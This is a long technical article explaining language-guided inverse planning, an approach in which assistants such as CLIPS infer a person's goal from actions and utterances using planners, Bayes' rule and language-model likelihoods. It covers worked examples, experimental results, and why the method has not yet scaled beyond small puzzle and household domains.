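# Why language-guided inverse planning has not scaled beyond small domains

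## How the method infers a goal from words and actions

Language-guided inverse planning infers what a person wants from what they do and say. A program that uses it keeps a list of goals the person might have, calculates how well each goal would explain the evidence so far, and chooses its own actions accordingly. It evaluates the person's actions with a planner, which searches for efficient sequences of actions that reach a goal, and the person's words with a language model, which assigns probabilities to text. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers developed the method partly to explain how people understand one another and partly to build assistants that can handle vague instructions. Most demonstrations so far use grid puzzles and simulated households.

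*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces its system, CLIPS (Cooperative Language-guided Inverse Plan Search), with a vague request, "Can you pass me the red key?", made when there are three red keys. A human player and a robot share a maze. The human wants one of four coloured gems, many of which are behind locked doors, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. A robot that took the request literally could bring her any of the three red keys. CLIPS also uses her movements to infer which one she needs. She is walking towards some gems and away from others, only some of the gems ahead of her are behind a red door, and for each of those, one red key is more convenient than the others. CLIPS infers that she wants the yellow gem and picks up the key she needs for it.

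*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person in a kitchen who says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. The remark could mean pasta or rice, and the boiling water makes pasta more likely in the robot's estimate. Several pasta dishes are still possible with the available ingredients, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white.

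### Planning in reverse

The arithmetic behind these inferences is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Applied to goals it reads:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the person had that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior, the method multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The set of candidate goals is called the goal space, and any goal missing from it gets no probability, whatever the person does.

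Bayes' rule doesn't specify where the likelihood comes from. Some earlier systems for recognising activities took the probabilities of actions as given, and others estimated them from large collections of recorded behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, derived them from a planner. A planner normally takes a goal and a map and produces a sensible course of action. Inverse planning uses the planner to find the goal that would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. This inference assumes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, that people tend to choose actions that achieve their desires efficiently, given what they believe.

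One of the mazes in the experiments shows what the planner contributes. A wall stands between a moving figure and two possible destinations, A at the upper right and B at the lower right. If the wall is solid, walking around its upper end is a good route to either destination. If the wall has a gap, the same walk is evidence against B, because a figure heading for B would have taken the short cut. The method needs no hand-written rule about gaps to infer this. The planner finds the shorter route to B, which makes the observed route improbable under B, and Bayes' rule then lowers the probability that B is the goal. Human observers also lowered their ratings of B in this situation.

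This also determines how much computation the method needs. To score a goal, the program must estimate how a person would pursue it, so it has to plan even for goals the person turns out not to have. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) traces the name Bayesian inverse planning to this simulation of plans towards each goal.

### The chain from goal to sentence

CLIPS extends the scheme to speech using a generative story, a step-by-step account of how the evidence might have arisen, with a probability for each step. The story involves a human principal who knows the goal and an assistant who does not.

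CLIPS assumes that the human starts with a goal, drawn from a fixed list on which every entry has the same prior probability. The list holds four gems in the maze and between six and twelve tasks in the simulated household. The human then works out a joint plan for reaching the goal, which covers both her actions and the assistant's. This plan is a policy that gives a probability for every action in every situation, so it still applies if something unexpected happens. She follows the plan and expects the assistant to do its share. At any step she may also speak. To do so, she picks out part of the plan, which CLIPS represents as a command in a formal notation, and puts the command into ordinary words to form an utterance. The assistant observes her actions and utterances and has to infer the goal, the plan and the command from them.

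A plan for the human alone would not work, because it would contain no reason for her to ask for a key. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) instead treat the team as one agent with one plan. This avoids modeling two separate minds, in which the human guesses what the robot believes about her, the robot guesses what she guesses, and so on, a regress that quickly becomes unmanageable. They acknowledge that the simplification is odd: "Why communicate the plan, if everybody knows what it is?" They defend it because it approximates the full regress with little computation, and because it matches a theory of cooperation in which each member of a group asks what "we" must want, given what we have done and said so far.

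Real people dawdle and take wrong turnings, so the story needs some slack. CLIPS gets it from a Boltzmann policy, a model of choice in which cheaper routes to the goal are exponentially more probable:

P(a | s) = exp(−β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available in s. Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the next action is a. (Some papers define Q as a negative cost and drop the minus sign. Ying and colleagues do this, and write 1/T where CLIPS has β.) The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. If two actions are available and one costs 2 more than the other, the policy gives the lower-cost action a probability of 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2. In a maze where every step costs 1, taking one step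 in the wrong direction and one step back adds a cost of 2.

Baker and colleagues point out that a high β fits efficient paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits almost all paths moderately well but none closely. CLIPS spreads a prior over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates that distribution as well, so if a person wanders, her later movements count for less. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes a known limit of the formula, which is that it accounts for random departures from the best route but not systematic ones.

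### How CLIPS scores a sentence

The utterance model gives the probability of a sentence under a given plan. It imitates a speaker who has a plan in mind and wants to mention the useful parts briefly. Suppose the system is testing the hypothesis that the human wants the yellow gem. She speaks at this step with some fixed probability. If she does, the program rolls out the joint plan, simulating a set number of steps and recording what each party would do. For example, the human walks left, the robot walks up, and the robot picks up a red key and hands it over.

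Most of these actions are not worth mentioning. The program keeps only the salient ones, and its designers decided by hand which kinds of action qualify. In the maze these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, along with the colours of the things involved. In the household they are acts of grabbing an item, together with the item's type. From the salient actions the program then takes a random subset, of at most three in the maze and four in the household, and this subset becomes the command. For the request about the red key it would look like this:

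(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 red)

The notation comes from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which programmers use to describe objects, actions and goals to a planner. CLIPS plans using a PDDL description of the whole maze.

In the last step, a language model receives the command and a list of examples, 18 for the maze and 12 for the household, each pairing a command with an English rendering. In one example, the command has the speaker pick up a blue key and the listener unlock a green door, and the rendering is "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" The program then looks up the probability that the model assigns to the human's actual sentence as a continuation of this text. This is the product of the probabilities of each successive word or word fragment, given everything before it. The model produces only this one number for each command and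 doesn't write text or choose a goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which are trained only to predict text, because their probabilities are more spread out than those of models with further tuning.

Before scoring the sentence, the program replaces the names of particular objects with variables, so "key1" in the command above stands for any red key. Plans that differ only in which of the three red keys they use therefore yield the same command, and the sentence gets the same score under each. The sentence can favour goals for which the robot should hand over a red key, but it can't identify which key. That choice comes from the joint plan for the inferred goal.

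### Updating the weights

Each hypothesis in CLIPS consists of a goal and a joint plan for reaching it, and each carries a weight. The weights start at the prior. At every step the program multiplies the weight w by two likelihoods:

w ← w × P(action | plan) × P(utterance | plan)

The first factor is the Boltzmann probability of what the human just did. The second requires a sum, since the assistant hears the sentence and never sees the command behind it:

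P(utterance | plan) = Σ P(utterance | command) × P(command | plan)

The sum covers every command the plan could have produced. "Can you get the red key?" could be a command to pick up a red key or to hand one over, and CLIPS weights each reading by its probability. At steps where the human says nothing, the program omits the second factor. After updating the weight of every hypothesis, the program divides each weight by the total to get the posterior.

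The full algorithm also multiplies by the probability of the change in the maze and the probability that the human would speak at all. The first depends on the actions taken and the second is a constant, so both are the same for every goal and cancel when the probabilities are normalized. The result does depend on the assumption that the human's movements and her choice of words are independent once the joint plan is settled, which is what allows their probabilities to be multiplied.

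Of the two parties' actions, CLIPS uses only the human's to infer her goal, even though the joint plan also predicts the assistant's. The assistant chose its own actions, so they are not evidence of what the human wants. If a robot that had been standing still while it listened treated its own idleness as part of the plan, it would infer that the human is pursuing a goal for which she needs no help, and it would go on standing still. An outside observer of the team can properly count both parties' actions, as Ying and colleagues did in 2023.

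When there are few hypotheses, the program can evaluate all of them, so the result is exact under the model. CLIPS did this in its published experiments. When there are more, the usual method is sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates the result by keeping a limited set of weighted hypotheses and updating it with each observation.

CLIPS then uses the posterior to choose the robot's actions. For each available action, it averages the estimated cost of reaching the goal over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. This lets the robot act while the goal is still uncertain. In one puzzle, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One gives access to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one without determining which gem the human wants.

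### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A human at a fork in a maze wants one of three gems, A, B or C, which have equal prior probability. A and B are to the left and C is to the right. The robot hands over a red key in the joint plans for A and C, but not in the plan for B. The human steps to the left and says, "Can you pass me the red key?"

The agent can step left or right. Stepping left is on the best path for both A and B, and stepping right would add 2 to the cost. For C, the reverse is true. With β = 1, the probability of stepping left is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881 under A and B, and 0.119 under C.

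For the utterance, suppose the plan for A yields two equally probable commands. The sentence has probability 0.039 under the first, which is to hand over a red key, and 0.001 under the second, which concerns a different step of the plan. Summing over commands, the sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.039 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.02 under A. Suppose the probability is also 0.02 under C, and 0.002 under B, whose plan has no use for a red key. These probabilities are small because there are so many ways to phrase a request. Their absolute size doesn't matter, since multiplying all three by the same number would leave the posterior unchanged.

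| Goal | Prior | Action likelihood | Utterance likelihood | Posterior, action only | Posterior, words only | Posterior, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.881 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.881 | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.119 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The sentence favours A over B by 10 to 1, while the step is equally likely under both goals. The step favours A over C by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and the sentence does not distinguish those two. Multiplying the likelihoods of the sentence and the step therefore ranks A first, because A is the only goal that explains both. The robot can now follow the joint plan for A, which specifies a particular red key.

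The result is sensitive to β. At β = 0.5 the human's step is weaker evidence, so the posterior of A falls to 0.68 and that of C rises to 0.25. At β = 2 the posterior of A is 0.89. It cannot exceed 0.91 however large β becomes, because the step does not distinguish A from B and the odds between them stay at 10 to 1.

Ying and colleagues report a case from their maze in which the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. She asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She would not need to ask if she wanted the green gem, and if she wanted the red gem, she would ask for the red door, which is nearer to it. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and the pair's later movements are needed to tell which one she wants.

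### Where the method came from

The treatment of actions goes back to *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), which described interpreting behaviour as inverting a model that generates it. Their 2009 psychology paper tested whether people reason this way. In its first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a figure moving through mazes and rated how likely each marked goal was. A version of the model that lets the figure change its goal on the way correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, while a version with a single fixed goal reached 0.82. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule and the changing-goal model agree on most paths, and differ when the latest steps are ambiguous but the earlier ones are informative. Like the fixed-goal version, CLIPS draws the goal once and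 keeps it throughout an episode.

The treatment of words descends from rational speech act theory, an account of how listeners get from the literal meaning of a sentence to what the speaker meant. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), set it out as a second application of Bayes' rule. The listener infers the state of the world w from an utterance u by supposing that the speaker chose u more or less rationally:

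P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w), where P(u | w) ∝ exp(α · U(u, w))

U is the usefulness of the utterance, which the theory measures by how sure a literal-minded listener would be of the truth after hearing it. The parameter α has the same role for utterances as β has for actions. In one example, there are three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker who can mention only a hat or glasses says "My friend has glasses." This is literally true of two faces, but a speaker whose friend wore the hat would probably have mentioned it, since only one face has a hat. With α = 1 and equal priors, the formula gives the face with only glasses a probability of 0.75. An extended version subtracts a penalty from U for long or difficult utterances.

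CLIPS keeps the general structure of this theory but simplifies its model of the speaker. This speaker picks a command at random from the salient actions, without comparing how informative the alternatives would be to a listener. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some reasons a speaker would prefer one sentence to another. In return, CLIPS can handle a wider range of language, because a language model can score almost any sentence someone might utter, while a theory of the older kind needs a stated meaning for every sentence it handles.

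The computational side comes from Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. SIPS infers goals from actions only. It models people as planners with limited patience who search ahead for a while, carry out the partial plan they have found, and then search again. To save computation, it extends its hypotheses about their plans only as new actions come in. SIPS can infer a goal even when the plan fails. In one of the paper's examples, a figure uses its only key on a door close to the blue gem, although it needed to collect two other keys first. It will never reach the gem, but SIPS still identifies the gem as its goal.

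Ying and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2023. Their version of SIPS went through every goal instead of sampling and replaced the limited-patience planner with a Boltzmann policy. It used Curie, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to calculate the probability of an instruction given the salient actions in the team's plan. The program observed a team but did not help it. It also assumed that a speaker mentions all the robot's salient actions in the single optimal plan, an assumption they called overly rational. A year later, CLIPS made the observer the team's assistant and replaced that assumption with the sum over possible commands.

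## What has been tested, and what scaling would mean

The main test of language-guided inverse planning so far is a set of 55 problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for CLIPS. Thirty use the maze of keys, doors and gems, which has four possible goals. The other 25 use VirtualHome, a simulated household where the human prepares food, sets a table or serves drinks. In most of them she takes a few actions and then gives an instruction, and the program has to estimate her goal and decide how to help.

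### The CLIPS experiments

The problems leave out information in different ways. Some instructions are ambiguous, such as a request for a red key when there are several. Others are incomplete, as when the human asks for a red key but will also need a blue one. Some say what both parties should do, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" In some mazes, several gems remain plausible even with all the evidence, so no method could always be certain of the right one. Each maze problem has a single instruction, because a second would have revealed the goal, but ten of the household problems have more than one, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!"

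For comparison, the researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 maze problems. Participants watched the human's movements, read the instruction, and ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal and every key or door the robot should deal with. The researchers also ran CLIPS with only the words and with only the actions, and gave the maze problems to GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images and text.

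| Method | Maze: probability on true goal | Maze: precision / recall of help | Household: probability on true goal | Household: precision / recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | – | – |

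Precision is the share of a method's chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms that it chose. Treating all goals as equally likely would give the true goal a probability of 0.25 in the maze, 0.17 in the household food scenario, which has six goals, and 0.08 in the other two household scenarios, which have twelve each.

In the maze, the words carry most of the information, and inference from actions alone is little better than guessing. In the household, using words and actions together works much better than using either alone. In one problem, for example, the human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request names the items, and the plates show how many of each she needs. However, the size of these gaps depends on the choice of problems, because the words alone would have been enough if every instruction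 had been complete and explicit.

The researchers also tested a program that follows the instruction literally, without inferring a goal. Its better version found only 54% of the right keys and doors in the maze, partly because it fetched one key when the human asked for one but needed two.

The experiments measured how much each program except GPT-4V helped by pairing it with a simulated human who knew the goal and planned efficiently. Plans made with the other programs were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those made with CLIPS in the maze, and 1.30 to 1.48 times as long in the household. No real person worked with CLIPS in these experiments, and CLIPS stopped updating its estimate of the goal once it had used all the evidence in the problem.

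CLIPS put more probability on the true gem than the human raters did, but the raters could only tick boxes, so someone who thought the yellow gem likely and the blue gem just possible couldn't show the difference. The agreement between CLIPS and the raters is more informative. Their average judgments correlated at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help, and CLIPS got the goal badly wrong in only one of the 30 mazes.

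The score for GPT-4V is weaker evidence. GPT-4V received the same rules as the human raters and the last frame of the animation they had watched, without worked examples, while CLIPS received an exact description of the maze in PDDL. The comparison therefore tests reading a picture as much as inferring a goal, and GPT-4V read the pictures poorly, naming objects that were not there and misjudging which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noticed that its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise coherent. They thought a strong language model might do significantly better with a symbolic description of the scene, but they did not report testing this. The gap of 0.74 to 0.29 between CLIPS and one 2023 model working from images does not show how CLIPS would compare with current models.

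An earlier study by Ying and colleagues tested more closely whether the method's inferences match people's. They showed 20 animated scenes from six mazes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the human's instruction. The model's estimates correlated with the average human judgment at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The researchers chose the model's setting for how rational the team was to fit these same judgments, but the correlation was high over a wide range of settings. The instruction mainly helped the model identify the true gem earlier. Before anyone had moved, the model gave that gem a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. By the end of the scene, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98.

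### Four senses of scale

The method has worked in grid puzzles and in a simplified version of VirtualHome, which models a household. The researchers wrote the household scenarios in PDDL for their planner, and note that others could translate them for VirtualHome's own simulators. They also listed the goals in advance. Whether this counts as a small domain depends on what scaling means. It could mean increasing at least four things: the number of goals, the size of the planning problem, the freedom of the language, or the range of domains a system can handle without new manual work.

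**More possible goals.** CLIPS handled at most twelve possible goals in these tests. In the table-setting scenario, the human wants plates, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, for one to four people, which makes twelve goals. Whenever there is cutlery, the number of forks matches the number of plates. If she could choose zero to four of each of the four items independently, there would be 624 possible goals, not counting an empty table.

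Inference from actions alone has scaled much further. In a word-spelling task with blocks, the version of SIPS in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* worked with hundreds of goals. Zhi-Xuan reports in *Research Statement* that it matched the accuracy of exact inference over up to 800 goals and took as little as 0.08 seconds per action. No equivalent result exists for CLIPS. When CLIPS was tested, the researchers supplied the goals and the language model scored sentences. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of two ways of recognising what a speaker intends, nevertheless introduces CLIPS as part of a shift away from goal spaces specified by hand.

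**Longer and larger planning problems.** An assistant in an office or a real kitchen would face longer plans, more objects and more available actions at each step. Here too, the best evidence concerns inference from actions alone. Zhi-Xuan reports that SIPS processes 10 to 75 actions per second on one ordinary processor. That is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the systems it was compared with. Those systems used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour. CLIPS planned in close to real time for most steps in the maze, but only after its designers had adapted the planner to mazes with keys and doors.

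**Freer language.** CLIPS accepts a wide range of wordings about a much narrower range of topics. In the household domain, every command is about grabbing items. A human helper might take "It's going to be a cold evening" as a reason to make stew instead of salad, but no command in CLIPS expresses that. The program would still calculate a score for the sentence under each goal, but the scores would have little to do with why the speaker said it.

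The number of possible commands also grows quickly. A plan with 20 actions worth mentioning allows 1,350 commands if each can include up to three actions, and 60,459 if each can include up to six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limited the number by discarding combinations that seemed unlikely. In the household domain, they discarded every command that mentioned an action by the speaker, because none of their test instructions did. The model therefore did not cover instructions such as "I'll get the plates, you get the glasses."

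CLIPS is still far from handling new domains without new hand-work, as its move from the maze to the household shows. The general algorithm stayed the same, but most of its settings changed. Besides describing the household and listing its goals, the designers chose new actions to count as worth mentioning, wrote new examples of commands and their English translations, and changed the rules for discarding commands. They also changed the assumptions about how much effort each action takes and how efficient the human is likely to be. CLIPS considered four possible sets of effort values in the maze but only one in the household. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* automates part of this work by having a language model translate a verbal description of a scene into a symbolic model, but its obstacle courses of trophies behind locked doors closely resemble the CLIPS maze.

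The published systems have reached the first kind of scale for actions in a suitable domain and made real progress on the second. They have shown neither for language-guided inference, and CLIPS's progress on the third kind is limited to wording.

### The claim that the method scales

Zhi-Xuan calls the approach as a whole "scalable." In Zhi-Xuan's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, the claim about hundreds of possible goals refers to SIPS. For CLIPS, the thesis claims that it can infer goals from ambiguous instructions and provide help far more reliably than language models can on their own. The evidence in the CLIPS paper for this claim is its comparisons with GPT-4V and the literal instruction follower.

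*GSAI Seminar July 2025* (Lummis, 2025) includes the abstract of a talk in which Zhi-Xuan was to present SIPS as scaling to hundreds of goals and long planning horizons, and then explain that SIPS can also use language models to interpret instructions. These are separate claims, though a reader could conclude that one system does both at that scale. The only language-guided system in the talk's reading list is CLIPS, and in *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan treats extending CLIPS to "much richer spaces of goals, instructions, and environments" as future work.

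The most ambitious plan for that work is WebAssistant, a program that would build on CLIPS to infer what a user wants on a website and then help with it. Zhi-Xuan describes it in a grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*. The program would rely on a new notation, the Web Agent Planning Language, to describe websites in enough detail for planning and inverse planning. The proposal schedules a prototype of the notation for the first year, an open-source browser extension and a paper for year two, and work on producing the website descriptions automatically only for the third year. The project would therefore begin with hand-built models, as CLIPS does, and leave the fourth sense of scale for later.

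WebAssistant does not appear to be available yet. The abstract of a January 2026 talk by Zhi-Xuan, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, mentions promising efficiency gains "in key application areas" but no results from a web assistant. This is not yet a sign of failure, because the browser extension is not due until around August 2027 if the proposal's years run from August 2025, when Zhi-Xuan took up a post at the National University of Singapore.

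Some newer systems have kept one part of the method and replaced another. One is Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog, which Ghose and colleagues used as a comparison for their own robot. It keeps probabilities for goals written in ordinary language and can add or remove goals during a conversation, so it doesn't need a fixed list. To judge how well a goal explains what the user has said, it has a language model play a user with that goal. However, it infers goals only from dialogue and has no planner to interpret actions.

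*MindZero* (2026) goes further by dropping explicit Bayesian inference. It trains a model that handles images and text to produce likely goals and their probabilities directly. The paper's reasons are that the number of possible hypotheses in the real world may be infinite and that scoring actions requires planning for every hypothesis. Estimates from both systems are harder to check than those from CLIPS.

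### Why the method might not scale

The case against the method rests on a series of requirements. Suppose someone opens her calendar, looks at Friday, opens a restaurant's website and types, "Can you sort out the evening?" To interpret this as CLIPS would, a program first needs a list of things she might want, such as booking a table, canceling one, inviting a colleague, moving a meeting that clashes with dinner, or finding a babysitter.

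Each goal on the list needs a plan, so a longer list means more planning, and she will not wait long for an answer. Planning also requires a formal model of the world, which here describes what each button on the calendar and the restaurant's site does, and under what conditions. An error in that model will distort the plans and therefore the probabilities of the goals.

Even with perfect plans, the program can learn from her clicks only if she behaves more or less as a planner would, and people check things twice, leave pages open and forget what they came for. Her words raise a similar problem, because the program assumes that they describe a useful part of an efficient plan. Finally, the language model must be calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives "sort out the evening" under each plan should match how often people with that plan would say something like it. It must not favour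 booking over cancelling just because the phrase is more closely associated with booking in its training text.

Every requirement depends on the ones before it. A better language model cannot restore a goal that is missing from the list, and a longer list is of little use if the planner can't process it fast enough. The computation required can also multiply. In the maze, CLIPS combined four goals with four sets of action costs, giving 16 combinations before counting the human's possible levels of efficiency or the commands she might have had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this part of the argument, writing that going through every hypothesis "breaks down" when there are enough goals, plans and commands.

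But a method doesn't have to meet these requirements in the same way as CLIPS. A program could generate likely goals as it goes along instead of starting with a full list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose concentrating computation on the most likely hypotheses, and having a language model translate a sentence into a few plausible commands instead of scoring it against every possible command. Action-only SIPS succeeded with hundreds of goals, which shows that at least one limit of the 2024 experiments came from how the researchers did the inference, not from Bayes' rule itself.

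Another explanation is that few people have tried. Zhi-Xuan and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, co-wrote all five main papers here: SIPS, NIPE, the 2023 study of teams, CLIPS and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. When Zhi-Xuan wrote *Research Statement*, the planning software behind CLIPS had 78 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects that interest them. The first milestone in the proposal for WebAssistant is to recruit a team. Zhi-Xuan attributes the slow progress of such approaches both to a lack of accessible software and to the amount of computation they require. CLIPS was supported by research funding from sources including DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

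The small number of researchers working on language-guided inverse planning does not show whether it can scale. Others may have neglected a promising method because language models offered quicker results, or they may have looked at its requirements and reasonably chosen other methods. The effects of remedies for those requirements would help distinguish a method that cannot scale from one that has not been scaled. If the obstacle is mostly a shortage of effort, a remedy for one requirement should not make the others harder to meet. With a deeper obstacle, the difficulty should reappear elsewhere, as it would if a program that no longer needed a list of goals came to depend on a language model to supply the right ones.

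## Goal spaces that can be listed and goal spaces that cannot

The difficulty of supplying the goal space depends on the domain. In the CLIPS maze, the designers could list the four gems. In other domains, the goals are combinations of parts, such as table settings with some number of plates, forks and glasses. A program could generate every combination, but there may be millions. In an open domain, people can want things that nobody anticipated, including things the program has no symbols for. If a robot's notation records only where food is and whether it is simmering, blended or cooked, the robot can't represent the goal of making a soup less salty than last week's.

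Faster computers and better algorithms help when the goals are numerous. They do not help when the right goal is missing.

### A goal with zero prior

A goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A goal with a tiny prior can still become probable if enough observations favour it. Suppose a goal starts at odds of one to a million against its only rival, and each observation is twice as probable under that goal as under the rival. After 20 observations the odds are about even, because 2 to the power of 20 is about 1.05 million. After 30, they are about 1,000 to 1 in the goal's favour.

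Since the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1, any probability that should have gone to a missing goal is shared among them. In the CLIPS table-setting scenario, every goal with bowls also includes cutlery. Suppose someone wants three plates and three bowls but no forks or knives. She puts out the plates and asks for the bowls. CLIPS would assign a high probability to one of the goals with cutlery and fetch forks and knives along with the bowls.

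A poor fit between the person's behaviour and the listed goals does not necessarily show that their real goal is missing from the list. CLIPS allows for erratic behaviour, and at its lowest β, 1/8, it gives the lower-cost of two actions a probability of only 0.56 when their costs differ by 2. Someone efficiently pursuing an unlisted goal can therefore be hard to distinguish from someone erratically pursuing a listed one. Designers could reserve some probability for "something else", but they would need another way to calculate the likelihood of actions under that entry, because a planner cannot produce a plan without a specific goal.

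### How the numbers grow

Listing more goals soon becomes impractical. With ten types of item and zero to four of each, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 table settings, counting the empty table. At 0.01 seconds per goal, evaluating all of them once takes about 27 hours, and the program has to update its estimate after every action. With an eleventh type of item, evaluating them once would take more than five days.

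*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the computation needed for exact inference as O(GBT), so it grows in proportion to the number of goals G, the planning budget per step B and the number of steps T. But G can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

Estimating how many of each item the person wants separately would require comparing only 50 hypotheses, five amounts for each of ten items. But the result would be only an approximation, because the parts of the goal depend on one another. People usually want as many forks as plates, and whether it is efficient to fetch a fork now depends on what else is in the same drawer.

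The number of possible commands also grows quickly with the number of salient actions. If a command can contain up to three actions, m salient actions allow m + m(m−1)/2 + m(m−1)(m−2)/6 commands. Going from 10 salient actions to 50 raises the number of commands from 175 to 20,875.

CLIPS prunes commands in the maze as well as in the household. In the maze it discards commands that have more than two types of action, that involve only the speaker acting, or that include dependent steps, such as picking up a key and then handing it over. A remark such as "I'm getting the blue key" therefore has no matching command, however informative it is.

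### Proposing goals instead of listing them

Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle may think of tea without considering everything else one can do in a kitchen. Open-ended SIPS, the version of SIPS in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, works similarly. It uses a proposal, a quick procedure that generates goals that would complete what the person has achieved so far. The paper tests it on Block Words, a game in which an agent spells a word by stacking lettered blocks and an observer tries to guess the word. In this game, the proposal generates words that would complete the partial word already stacked.

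After each action, the program does the following:

1. It draws N new goals from the proposal. If the agent has just put "i" on top of "nk", for example, the proposal may suggest "pink".
2. It plans for each new goal and calculates how well the plans explain all the agent's actions so far, including those before the proposal suggested the goal.
3. It gives each new goal a weight, using the formula below.
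4. It updates the plans for the goals it has kept from earlier steps, and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. It resamples, drawing N goals from the whole collection in proportion to their weights and merging duplicates. Improbable goals tend to drop out.

The weight of a new goal g is

w = P(g, plans, actions) / Q(g)

The numerator combines the goal's prior with the probability of the plans and actions given that goal. Q(g) is the probability that the proposal produces g in the current situation. Dividing by Q corrects for the proposal producing some goals more often than others. Suppose the numerator is 0.02 for two goals, but the proposal produces the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. Their weights are then 0.05 and 0.2. The first goal is produced four times as often but has a quarter of the weight each time, so the two goals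 receive equal total weight on average.

If the agent now stacks "t" on "p", "pink" becomes improbable, because someone spelling "pink" needs to move the "p" and would not put another block on top of it. The proposal alone might keep generating "pink", since "ink" is still on the table, but inverse planning lowers the weight of "pink".

### The Block Words experiment

The researchers tested the method on 16 puzzles with 100 participants in the United States, who each saw eight. The participants knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The animation paused at several points so they could add or remove guesses. In some puzzles, completing the visible letters was enough to find the word. In others, a later action ruled out a tempting completion, the opening moves were misleading, or the word was uncommon.

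The researchers compared people's guesses with those of open-ended SIPS, the proposal alone, and exact inference over every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the puzzle). They measured similarity by intersection over union. For each word, they took the smaller and the larger of the probabilities given by people and by the program. They then divided the sum of the smaller values across all words by the sum of the larger ones. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

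The best-fitting version of open-ended SIPS scored 0.35 for similarity to human guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and between 0.30 and 0.32 for the proposal alone. Comparing one half of the participants with the other half gave a score of 0.44. Open-ended SIPS was therefore somewhat closer to human guesses than the alternatives were, but not as close as the two halves were to each other. The researchers had also chosen its settings to fit these same guesses.

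Similarity to people matters for a theory of human thinking. Someone building an assistant would care more about accuracy and speed:

| Method | Samples (N) | Average probability on true word | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | – | 0.186 | 0 | 37.95 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 2 | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 5 | 0.197 | 0.146 | 0.67 |
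| Open-ended SIPS | 10 | 0.191 | 0.108 | 1.18 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 20 | 0.204 | 0.080 | 2.14 |
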